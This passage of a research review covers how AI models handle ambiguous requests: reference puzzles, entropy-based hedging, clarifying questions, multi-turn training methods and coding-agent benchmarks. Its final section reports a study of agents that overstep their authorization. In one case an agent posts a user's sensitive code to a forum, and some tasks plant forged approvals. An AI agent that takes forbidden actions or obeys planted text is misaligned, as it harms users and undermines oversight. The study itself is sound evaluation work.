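in units called nats. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one piece. When $n$ pieces are equally likely and the others are impossible, it is $\ln n$, so $e^H$ converts any entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely pieces. The maximum for 24 pieces is 3.18 nats.

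First they varied the instruction. The most specific version gave the piece's number, color and pattern, and the vaguest was "Place the next piece." As the instructions became vaguer, average entropy rose from 1.29 nats, equivalent to a choice among 3.6 equally likely pieces, to 2.77 nats, equivalent to 16. The error rate rose from 0% to 77%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also, sensibly, placed a piece much less often when the instruction was vague.

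The low end of this range is odd. When the instruction contained the piece's number, there was nothing to doubt and the choices were always right, yet the stated beliefs were spread over the equivalent of more than three pieces. This spread increased with the difficulty of the instruction, but its absolute size could be misleading.

The researchers then kept the instruction the same and changed the other pieces. They compared three boards: one where the target was the only piece of its kind, the original board, and one with five added pieces that looked like the target. Errors rose from 19% on the first board to 50% on the third, but entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats at each of the two steps. Each of the four steps toward vaguer instructions had added 0.31 to 0.51 nats. The similar pieces also did not generally make the models hold back from placing a piece.

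Poelitz and colleagues give the example instruction "place the spiral piece". Entropy should be near zero if there is one spiral, and about 1.8 nats if there are six and nothing else helps to choose between them. The observed rise over both steps was at most 0.4 nats.

The models had moved their belief from one piece to another without spreading it out. With pictures, the likeliest piece changed on 38% of turns between the two boards, and in 79% of those cases the new favorite was one of the similar pieces. The favorite's probability was nearly as high as before. Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because similar pieces reduced accuracy even more when the models received a written list instead of pictures. The models seem to have found one piece that fitted the words and given too little weight to the others. Qwen3-VL-8B made a similar mistake with the maps when it took one matching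 landmark as a sign that both partners meant the same thing.

So the household robot would probably be unsure about "pass me that thing", but it might not be unsure about "the round basket with the lid", even with two such baskets on the shelf. The second request is more dangerous because the woman thinks she has been clear and has no reason to check.

### How often models ask

The researchers measured the second ability by replaying individual instructions to three models and counting how often each asked for clarification. The last column gives the share of each model's placements that were wrong.

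| Model | Asked, with pictures | Asked, with a written list | Wrong placements, with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 33% |

With the basket example's penalties (1 for a mistake, 0.2 for a question), all three models would have done better by asking every time. Asking that often would tire a partner, but the result shows that the models were far from asking too much. The questions they did ask were good, since nearly all named the confusing piece. GPT-5 also timed its questions better than the others, asking on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of the turns where the Worker had chosen the right one.

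All three models were more likely to hold back when the entropy of their elicited beliefs was high. This fits *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), in which researchers from Google DeepMind and Princeton found that raising the confidence signals inside language models made them decline to answer less often, and lowering the signals made them decline more often. But when the models in the puzzle did place a piece, entropy predicted their errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66 with pictures. Expressing doubt whenever entropy was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones, across both pictures and written lists.

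Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't solve the problem. Ali and colleagues gave three models a simpler task, in which a person described one of three colored grids. GPT-5-mini asked a question in 13% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 24%, while the 7B version almost never asked. GPT-5-mini was fairly good at choosing when to ask. In an earlier run without questions, it was right on 71% of the grids it later asked about, compared with 91% of all grids. The larger Qwen model asked about easy grids as often as hard ones.

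Only 42% of that model's questions were relevant to the task. Others were as general as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" One of the researchers answered all 116 questions, and rewrote the description when the question didn't help. Accuracy on those grids was 78% before the answers and 74% after them. The difference is only four grids, but good answers should have raised accuracy. Under the scoring used above, the model's average penalty for asking about these grids would have been about 0.46, twice the penalty for guessing.

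*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to get models to ask clarifying questions only when they should. The researchers tested three open models with 8 billion parameters on ambiguous and clear questions about pictures. On the set designed to prompt clarifying questions, the models almost never asked by default. An instruction to ask raised the rate for one of them, Qwen3-VL, to 44%. Combining the instruction with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes, raised the rate to 92%.

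The same treatment also made the models cautious about clear questions. Across both question sets, they asked for clarification or listed several possible answers for 86% of ambiguous questions and 66% of clear ones. Riedler and colleagues then added a classifier that predicted whether a question was ambiguous and steered the model toward or away from caution. This reduced the rates to 74% for ambiguous questions and 17% for clear ones. When the researchers replaced the classifier's predictions with the correct labels, the models behaved appropriately on 87% to 96% of the set with clarification questions. So the models could ask for clarification when steered to do so, and most of the difficulty was in recognizing when they needed to.

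The classifier used Qwen3-VL's internal activity and was right 77% of the time on that set, although the model hardly ever asked questions. The internal activity may therefore contain some information about ambiguity that doesn't show in the model's responses. However, the ambiguous questions in this set were made by removing details from clear ones, so the classifier may have learned to detect vague wording. The puzzle models were also sensitive to vague wording, but that sensitivity did not help them with similar pieces.

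To avoid interrupting, a model could state its assumption and carry on, much as the Minecraft builders did. But in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 5.7% of the 471 answers that language models gave to questions with missing context stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. The models' wrong answers expressed uncertainty about as often when the question was incomplete as when it was complete. None of these experiments included the stronger models released in the second half of 2026.

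### What people do with a hedge

The last two abilities are the person's. Poelitz and colleagues recruited 210 people in the UK to judge recorded puzzle conversations from the Helper's point of view. Participants saw the target pattern and the conversation up to a message from GPT-4.1, the Worker. They rated how likely it was that the Worker had placed the right piece and how confident the Worker sounded. Then they chose whether to accept the placement, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction.

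The recordings came from the first two puzzles in sessions without a shared view, where only about 36% of the placements were right. Each participant saw one of five versions, with about 42 people per version. The placements were the same in every version.

| What participants received | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
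| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Message with a precise description | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own entropy | 60% | 50% | 57 |

People who saw only the original messages accepted right and wrong placements equally often. They had little information to judge by, because GPT-4.1 often described its piece vaguely or repeated the Helper's own words. For example, if a Helper asks for the spiral and GPT-4.1 replies that the spiral is in place, the Helper can't tell that it is the wrong spiral.

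A precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points without reducing acceptance of correct ones. This is useful because the Worker doesn't need to detect its own uncertainty. It only has to describe what it placed so that the Helper can compare the description with the target. But the researchers supplied these descriptions and made sure they were accurate. A model that confuses two spirals may well describe the one it was supposed to place instead of the one it placed.

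Hedging only wrong placements brought a further drop of 21 points (p = 0.049). People who read these hedges did about as well as those who could see the board. However, no assistant could produce them, because the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements.

In the final version, the researchers used the model's own doubt to decide when to hedge, adding a hedge whenever the entropy of the elicited belief was above 1.34 nats. This flagged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the flagged placements were wrong. That is only slightly better than flagging placements at random, since about 64% of all placements were wrong.

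The hedges still affected people's decisions. When a correct placement had a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% with the description alone to 49%. When a wrong placement had one, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, but the difference was not significant. Acceptance of wrong placements without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as a sign that the Worker was sure.

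Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The hedges clearly worked worse than well-aimed ones, but the study did not establish that they were worse than no hedges. Based on the averages in the table, people made the right decision (accepting a right placement or questioning a wrong one) about 56% of the time with descriptions alone and about 54% of the time with hedges based on entropy. The harm would probably be greater with a better Worker, because more of the misplaced hedges would fall on right placements. If 53% of placements had been right, as in the full set of recordings, and people had reacted the same way, the figures would have been 62% and 55%.

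This was also a hard test of the model's own doubt, because on the recordings used in the study, its elicited beliefs were no better than chance at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). Hedges based on a better signal might help, and GPT-5.5's entropy predicted its errors somewhat better than GPT-4.1's did. Nobody has tried such hedges with human partners in this task.

All the participants judged recorded turns, so their choices didn't change the conversation. They never had to wait for an answer, and they never saw whether a more specific instruction led to the right piece. They also never found out which hedges were justified, whereas a real partner could learn over time to ignore an assistant that hedges at random. The study therefore shows when people would try to repair a mistake, but not how often the repair would succeed. The results of GPT-4.1's corrections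 and Qwen's questions suggest that repairs might often fail.

People also found the interaction smoothest with the messages that misled them. Those who saw the original messages rated its smoothness at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for well-aimed hedges and 3.0 for the view of the board. A developer who chose between these versions by these ratings would pick the one in which users accepted 78% of the mistakes.

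## Training models to adapt to a partner

Ratings of single messages also shape how models behave. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on preference data. A rater reads a conversation and picks the better candidate for the assistant's next reply. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred ones. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open data set, more than 6,400 annotators judged only the last assistant turn.

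A clarifying question does badly under this procedure because its benefit comes a turn later. Suppose two-thirds of the people who ask the robot for the round basket mean basket 1, and the rest mean basket 2. If the robot fetches basket 1, two-thirds of the raters will be satisfied. If it asks "Which one?", none of them has a basket yet, though all of them would be satisfied after one more exchange.

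It is less clear how much the one-turn format of preference data explains why models rarely ask questions. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found that language models clarify and acknowledge less than people do, and that training on current preference data reduced both behaviors further. So something in the data discourages them, but it may be that raters dislike questions, rather than the one-turn format. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, attribute the problem to the format but say that this is speculation.

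Preference training also tends to make replies longer, according to two 2024 papers that Vaduguru and colleagues cite. This may be why models fail to shorten repeated descriptions, but that is again conjecture.

### What a transcript leaves out

In *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) raise the problem that a model trained on recorded dialogue is always continuing somebody else's conversation, which puts it in the position of Schober and Clark's overhearers. Better ratings would not fix this. The transcript shows that a listener asked a question, but not what the listener had failed to understand, and another listener might have asked a different question or none at all.

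They tested this in a small pilot with CoDraw, a game in which one player tells another how to arrange clip art. Three annotators looked at 90 moments from recorded games and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The original player had asked at half of them, while the annotators chose to ask at between 36% and 85%. The annotators hardly agreed on when to ask. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.10, and it fell to 0.02 when the researchers counted the original player as a fourth annotator.

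The annotators predicted the original player's questions with an average F1 of 0.51, about what a coin toss would score on their sample. Madureira and Schlangen remark that this is not much better than the best trained models, which reached 0.41. The comparison is unfair to the models, because a coin toss would score only about 0.18 in the game as a whole, where about 11% of the follower's utterances are requests for clarification. If the models were tested at that rate, they had learned something about when players ask.

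The pilot, which Madureira and Schlangen call preliminary, suggests that a transcript does not determine when a person will ask. A model might still learn to ask well, since an assistant should ask when the answer would help, which may not be when a particular player asked. Madureira and Schlangen accept that a useful system need not behave like a person. They see reinforcement learning, in which the model takes part in conversations itself, as a better framework, but it requires a convincing conversation partner.

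### Training during the conversation

The most direct way to adapt a model to a partner is to keep training it while they talk. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, did this with an image-captioning model and 57 people. On each trial, a person described one of four similar photographs in a single message, and the model chose one. The system then adjusted the model's weights in a few small steps to increase

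$$\log P_\theta(u \mid o) + \log P_\theta(o \mid u) - R$$

where $u$ is the message, $o$ is the correct photograph and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Raising $P_\theta(u \mid o)$ teaches the model that this person describes the photograph in these words. Raising $P_\theta(o \mid u)$ teaches it that the words do not mean one of the other three. $R$ is a penalty for changing how the model describes unrelated images. The scheme is a neural version of the CHAI model, with the original weights as the community's language and the adjusted weights as the partner's.

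The model's accuracy rose from 37% to 93% over six repetitions, where guessing would give 25%. A copy with fixed weights remained only slightly above chance on the same messages, so the gain did not come from people finding words that the model already understood. Learning one set of photographs lowered accuracy on others by 10% without the penalty and by 2% with it.

This method adapted to real individuals and improved understanding. However, the researchers deliberately chose photographs that the model found hard to tell apart, and they tested each person's language on only four. Newer models can get much of the same benefit by rereading the conversation, as GPT-4 and Claude did in Hua and Artzi's listening test, so the method is now mostly of historical interest.

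### Learning from a listener's mistakes

Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) trained a speaker model in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*. The speaker and listener look at the same simulated room from different places. The room contains three balls, and only the speaker can see which is the target. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, described the target in 200 scenes, and three people tried to identify it from each description.

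A wrong choice is useful here because it shows which ball the description fits better. If $x$ is the description, its reward after a misunderstanding was

$$p(x \mid \text{chosen ball}) - p(x \mid \text{intended ball})$$

which pushes the model to keep those words for the ball that the listener chose. A description that worked earned a reward of 1.

Training raised the success rate with human listeners from 58.9% to 69.3% on 1,375 test scenes, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4o and 90.6% for human speakers. The average description shrank from 61.1 tokens to 15.6, about the human length, although the reward did not include length. When the researchers rewarded only successes, descriptions stayed at 54.6 tokens, so the model apparently learned to leave things out from its mistakes. The share of analyzed descriptions that referred to the listener's viewpoint also rose, from 3.2% to 20.6%.

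The speaker model thus became better at communicating with people in general. It could not adapt to any particular listener, because each listener received one description and had no history with it, so its shorter descriptions were not conceptual pacts.

### Learning to shorten from television scripts

Hua and colleagues looked for examples of pacts in 2,000 television scripts. They used a program to find places where characters mentioned something again in fewer words, then turned these into two kinds of preference pair. The first kind marks the short phrase as better than repeating the long one at a later mention. The second marks the long phrase as better at the first mention, since nobody has yet heard what the short one refers to. The second kind guards against shortening too early, as GPT-5.5 did in its first basket labels.

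The scripts yielded about 11,000 pairs for later mentions and 10,000 for first mentions. The researchers first taught two open models to write a special marker before each later mention. They then trained the models on the pairs, raising the probability of each preferred version and lowering that of the other.

The main test was the game without pictures, with GPT-4o-mini as the listener. Over six rounds, the trained Gemma-2-9B shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the trained Llama-3.1-8B by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. People got down to 17.3 characters. The trained models also introduced fewer new words as the game went on. Their accuracy started a little below the original models' and ended close to it, so training made the messages shorter but did not improve understanding.

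The models were not trained on this game. The habit also carried over to conversations in which an assistant uses a document to answer questions about public services. Across 481 test cases, GPT-4o judged the trained Gemma's wording more concise than the original model's in 121 and less concise in 45, with most of the rest tied. Training barely changed either model's score on a test of general ability.

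So an overhearer can learn some of these skills. A transcript may not show why a listener asked a question, but it does show speakers shortening their descriptions, which a model can copy. The model may still miss part of the skill, because the training pairs don't record whether the listener understood. Hua and colleagues left teaching a model to return to a fuller description when its partner is confused for future work, and they did not test the trained models with human listeners.

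### Rewarding success and brevity together

Vaduguru and colleagues used no human dialogue to teach shortening. They had a speaker model and a listener model play repeated games with four pictures. At every turn, the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions of the target $c$, and the listener guessed from each one separately. Let $V$ be the set of candidates, $|u(t)|$ the number of words in candidate $t$, and $l(t)$ the listener's guess. The best candidate is the shortest one that worked:

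$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in V,\; l(t) = c} |u(t)|$$

Training then teaches the speaker to prefer $t^*$ to every candidate that was longer or failed:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(t^*, t) : t \in V,\;\; |u(t)| > |u(t^*)| \;\text{ or }\; l(t) \neq c\}$$

Suppose the candidates for a basket turn out as follows.

| Description | Words | Did the listener find the basket? |
|---|---|---|
| "the round wicker basket with the dark handle" | 8 | Yes |
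| "the basket with the open weave" | 6 | No |
| "round basket, dark handle" | 4 | Yes |
| "round basket" | 2 | No |

The combined rule ranks "round basket, dark handle" above the other three. A rule based on success alone would rank the two descriptions that worked equally, and a rule based on length alone would rank "round basket" first. Subtracting a penalty for each word from a score for success, as in the Rational Speech Acts calculation, would have required finding a suitable size for the penalty. Pairs avoid this because length matters only once a description has worked.

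The rule never compares a description with earlier ones of the same picture. A listener that has read the earlier rounds can follow a shorter description, so $t^*$ tends to shrink and messages get shorter, much as in the CHAI simulations by Hawkins and colleagues. Vaduguru and colleagues showed the listener the pictures again in a new order before each guess to stop it from copying a label from an earlier round.

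The trained speaker, based on Gemma-3-12B, was tested with people on pictures it had not seen in training. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and the success rate rose by about 16%. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and the success rate rose by 27%. The speaker also introduced fewer and fewer new words. Because the descriptions became shorter, more consistent and easier to understand at the same time, this is the best evidence so far that training can produce conventions with real people.

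The speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people than the one trained for both success and brevity, although it wrote much longer messages. A speaker trained only for brevity fell to near-chance accuracy on photographs, but Vaduguru and colleagues tested it only with model listeners. Their claim that both rewards are necessary therefore rests partly on simulation. The amount by which messages shorten also varies between models. With GPT-5-mini as the listener, a speaker based on another model, Pixtral, shortened its messages by only 13%.

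The people and pictures were new, but the speaker had trained on the same game. It is also unclear how closely the speaker was following its partner. It could see every guess, but when most guesses are right, a speaker that ignored them and shortened every repeated description would do almost as well. Replacing the listener halfway through would be one way to find out. People go back to longer descriptions when the listener is new, but a speaker that has learned only to shorten would not.

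### Judging a question by what it leads to

None of these four methods lets the listener ask questions, so they cannot teach a model when to ask. Zhang and colleagues addressed this using factual questions that can have several correct answers, depending on what the person means. For each question, the model proposes several clarifying questions. A simulated user with a particular answer in mind replies to each, and the model then gives its final answer. The researchers repeat this for every intended answer and rank the clarifying questions by how many users get the answer they had in mind. Another version of the model can also answer directly, and must do so when asking brings no advantage.

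The table shows how well the final answers matched what the different users wanted, as F1 scores out of 100. The last two methods ranked the same candidate questions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitate examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then rank questions with a one-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
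| Then rank questions by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by the final answers clearly worked best, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of looking a turn ahead. The one-turn reward model was trained on general preferences, while the new method could check the final answers against the correct ones.

The gains may also be smaller with real people. Training Llama 2 to ask clarifying questions raised its score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. However, GPT-4 simulated the user and had the correct answer in its prompt. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Real users who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so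 they can't give such hints.

The version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering was hardly better than chance at recognizing ambiguity. Its choices agreed with human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was somewhat better at recognizing questions it could safely answer immediately (61.9% against 55.4%).

### Rewarding the whole conversation

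Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the reward from one exchange to the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply $m$, a simulated user and the model play out a few more turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of these continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,S - \min(\lambda n,\, 1) + J\,\bigr]$$

$S$ measures how good the resulting document, program or solution is. $n$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $J$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the conversation was. This reward also combines success with a penalty, but here the penalty covers everything the user reads and writes.

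The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the original model and with a version prompted to ask questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user.

| Task and score | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to the goal document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: programs that passed the tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Math: correct solutions (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

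Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM achieved an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model, with absolute gains of 2 to 4 points. Its conversations were also shorter.

The best evidence for the argument about one-turn rewards comes from a further experiment on the writing task. The researchers trained other versions with rewards for the immediate reply, including one that used the same three ingredients without looking ahead, and these did worse than the versions that looked ahead. An example from the coding task suggests why. A user asked for a program to split a text into words. One reply made several assumptions and wrote the program, while another asked what the user needed. A judge of helpfulness preferred the program, which was wrong, but the reward for the whole conversation strongly favored asking. So one-turn rewards can discourage useful questions, at least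 with a simulated user. It is still unknown how much they explain the behavior of commercial assistants.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. People took longest with the version prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating them. But a CollabLLM user also said it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". Training had made the model more likely to ask questions, but it still didn't reliably use what its partner had told it.

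Some of what CollabLLM learned from training on coding transferred to a reading test. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model. CollabLLM asked more often on both kinds of question, but the gap between them widened from 7 points to 25.

A reward for the whole conversation doesn't show which turn earned it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this gets harder to work out as interactions grow longer. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) estimates a separate reward for each turn from the final outcomes, and reports that this improved training for math tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for each clarifying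 question, using a fixed model to estimate how much information the question gained. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of messages, so a question raises the total reward only if its benefit exceeds the penalty it adds.

### Who plays the user

Most of these methods depend on a simulated user, because people can't replay a conversation thousands of times. If the simulated user always answers promptly and clearly, asking questions has fewer drawbacks in training than in real use, where people misunderstand questions or stop answering them. An assistant trained this way could end up asking too many questions.

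Several researchers also train the simulated users that assistants practice with. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user first, then keeps it fixed while the assistant practices with it. It also draws on the simulator's thoughts and reactions to give the assistant feedback on individual replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares assistants that practiced with a trained simulator to assistants that practiced with one that only follows a prompt. It tests them on written tasks with checklists, which measure how well they follow instructions but not whether they adapt to a person.

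*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a user simulator when a language model judge can't tell its reply from the real user's. Human judges also found the resulting replies more humanlike than those from other training methods. But the simulator may learn to exploit errors that the language model judge misses. If the judge doesn't notice that a simulated user is unrealistically patient, an assistant trained with the simulator will practice with a partner who never gets tired of its questions.

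## From picture matching to assistants that do real work

People who use AI agents at work usually want a task done, such as changing a program or tidying an inbox, and the agent can edit files and send messages to do it. As in picture matching, requests leave things out, and the two sides see different things. A developer may know that customers still depend on an old feature, while the agent sees only the code. A wrong action can also do far more harm than a misplaced picture.

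Other parts are easier. Files already have names, so the user and the agent don't have to agree on them, and users can write long instructions or attach whole documents. An agent that isn't sure which of two settings files a user means can often open both and see which one the program reads. This requires nothing from the user, and it can change whether the agent should ask. With the basket example's penalties, an agent that is two-thirds sure should ask. If opening the files makes it 95% sure, it should act, because the average penalty for acting is only 0.05, compared with 0.2 for asking.

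In much of this work, then, identifying what the user is referring to is easier than understanding their purpose and preferences, which picture matching hardly tests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their questions. It uses two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an agent that searches for sources and writes long reports. In 203 cases, a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them the final version contained something the first had lacked. Of these 176, 45% added a limit such as a period or a place, 37% added a precise term, and 33% added a preference about the answer. The missing terms are closest to the basket problem, since someone who writes "pain relievers" may have one class of drug in mind. Three people are too few for these percentages to generalize, but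 the results suggest that vague names are only one of several gaps in people's questions.

### Corrections in the chat logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how people and models establish understanding outside the laboratory. They compared logs of people talking with OpenAI models (from WildChat, a public collection) and with Microsoft's Bing Chat to MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled what each turn did, such as clarifying or correcting, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators (an average F1 of 0.75).

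They report that models were a third as likely as humans to start a clarification. This figure compares the models, which clarified in 2% of their turns, with their own users, who did so in 6%. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the logs don't show that models clarify less than a person would in the same role. The evidence of a gap is stronger for follow-up questions, which build on an earlier turn to get more information. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the models did, while users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many as their human assistants.

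When people talked to models, about 23% of their turns repaired a misunderstanding or reworded an earlier request, compared with 7% when they talked to a human assistant. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5%. The datasets contain different tasks, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the difference may come from what people were asking for.

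Early signs of failure in a conversation predicted more of them. In WildChat, a user's first turn had a 12% chance of being a correction or a similar sign of failure. After a turn like this, the chance that the next turn would be one too was 30%. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. One failure may cause another, perhaps because the model keeps building on its mistake. But a hard request or a demanding user would produce the same pattern even if the failures didn't affect each other.

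Shaikh and colleagues then made a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from a request whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up, and selected the requests it predicted correctly and most confidently. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded as the benchmark required to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but only 2% of the others. The benchmark is strict. For example, it expects a clarifying question after "What causes tailbone pain?", although many people would rather read a list of causes first. The 2% is therefore good evidence that these models almost never opened with a question, but weaker evidence about how often they should have.

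### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A user may give the model everything it needs but spread it over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. One conversation began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Only later did the user mention that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

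Fifteen models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the original in one message. Breaking the instruction into pieces explained little of the drop, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers sent all the pieces together as a list. The models could still do the tasks on a good run, but the gap between a good run and a bad one on the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

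The models did worse largely because of their own earlier answers. They tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that solution after the user had supplied the missing facts. A further test with GPT-4o on four of the tasks separated the effect of the earlier conversation from the effect of scattered information. GPT-4o scored 59 when the instructions were scattered across messages, 77 when the user also restated them all in a final message, and 91 when the same list was the first message. So a user whose conversation had gone wrong would have done better to start a new one with all the instructions in the first message.

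The human directors in the tangram task could safely start with a poor description because the matcher helped improve it. With these models, a poor start made the result worse.

The test was somewhat artificial because the simulated user revealed only one missing detail per turn. A model could not get all the details at once by asking for them, but it would have had them all by the end if it had just waited. Reasoning models did no better than the rest, though all 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

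### Software from an incomplete request

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and more realistic test, measures how missing information affects a coding agent's work. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions of a simulated client who knows the full requirements. A second model checks the client's replies. The agent then writes the software without further contact, and it passes the task only if the software passes every test.

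GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed 67% of the tasks. For two weaker models, the researchers varied how much the agent could find out.

| Coding model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate by 43 points, and having the full requirements would have raised it by another 26. The model failed the remaining 25% of tasks even with the full requirements. So after it had asked its questions, missing information still caused about as many failures as limited programming skill.

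The figures for agents that had no contact with the client probably exaggerate the harm of not asking. The tests run each program with a fixed command and fixed inputs and outputs, so an agent that never asked could fail by choosing a different but sensible command, even though a real client might have been happy with the program.

Models seldom misunderstood what the client told them plainly. When the request left out a requirement and the client later disclosed it in full, models got it wrong about 3% to 6% of the time. This suggests the larger problem was failing to obtain the information. But a single round of questions could not obtain all of it. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 31% of the requirements missing from the request came up after the first quarter of the recorded exchange.

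*SWE-Clar* shows how much clarifying questions help, but not whether agents would ask them unprompted, because it instructed agents to clarify important details. *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, also instructs them to ask when a request is ambiguous. When agents decide for themselves whether to ask, the results resemble those from the puzzle with the hidden board. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide often miss necessary questions, while an older method based on disagreement between sample programs produces many unnecessary ones. However, a model trained for *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's success on underspecified programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

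Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave the incomplete questions to three research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, without telling them to look for gaps. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports satisfied less of the original question, especially when it had lost a limit or a technical term. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the graders used the complete question, which the agents had never seen. The citations supported the text about as well as before, so a reader who checked them might not realize that the report answered a broader question.

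In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more in score than reports from agents that noticed no gap. The most likely reason is that agents noticed only the larger gaps. Stating an assumption still lets the reader catch the error, but the scores did not measure this benefit.

### When an agent oversteps

A vague request can also lead an agent to do more than its user authorized. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The researchers ran every task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning and in three agent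 systems. The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

Every task contains something that tempts the agent to overstep, so the 19.2% rate doesn't represent everyday use. It also includes failures other than misread intent. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the temptation is malicious text planted in the agent's path, such as a forged approval. Other tasks contain an instruction with two plausible readings, or an approved procedure that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. An agent that picks the wrong reading has misunderstood its user, but one that takes the shortcut may have understood the request correctly. The published results don't give a separate rate for each kind of temptation, so readers can't tell how much of the 19.2% comes from misunderstanding.

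In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious ones, so malicious texts do not explain most of the overstepping. The ordinary pressures include both ambiguous wording and tempting shortcuts, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

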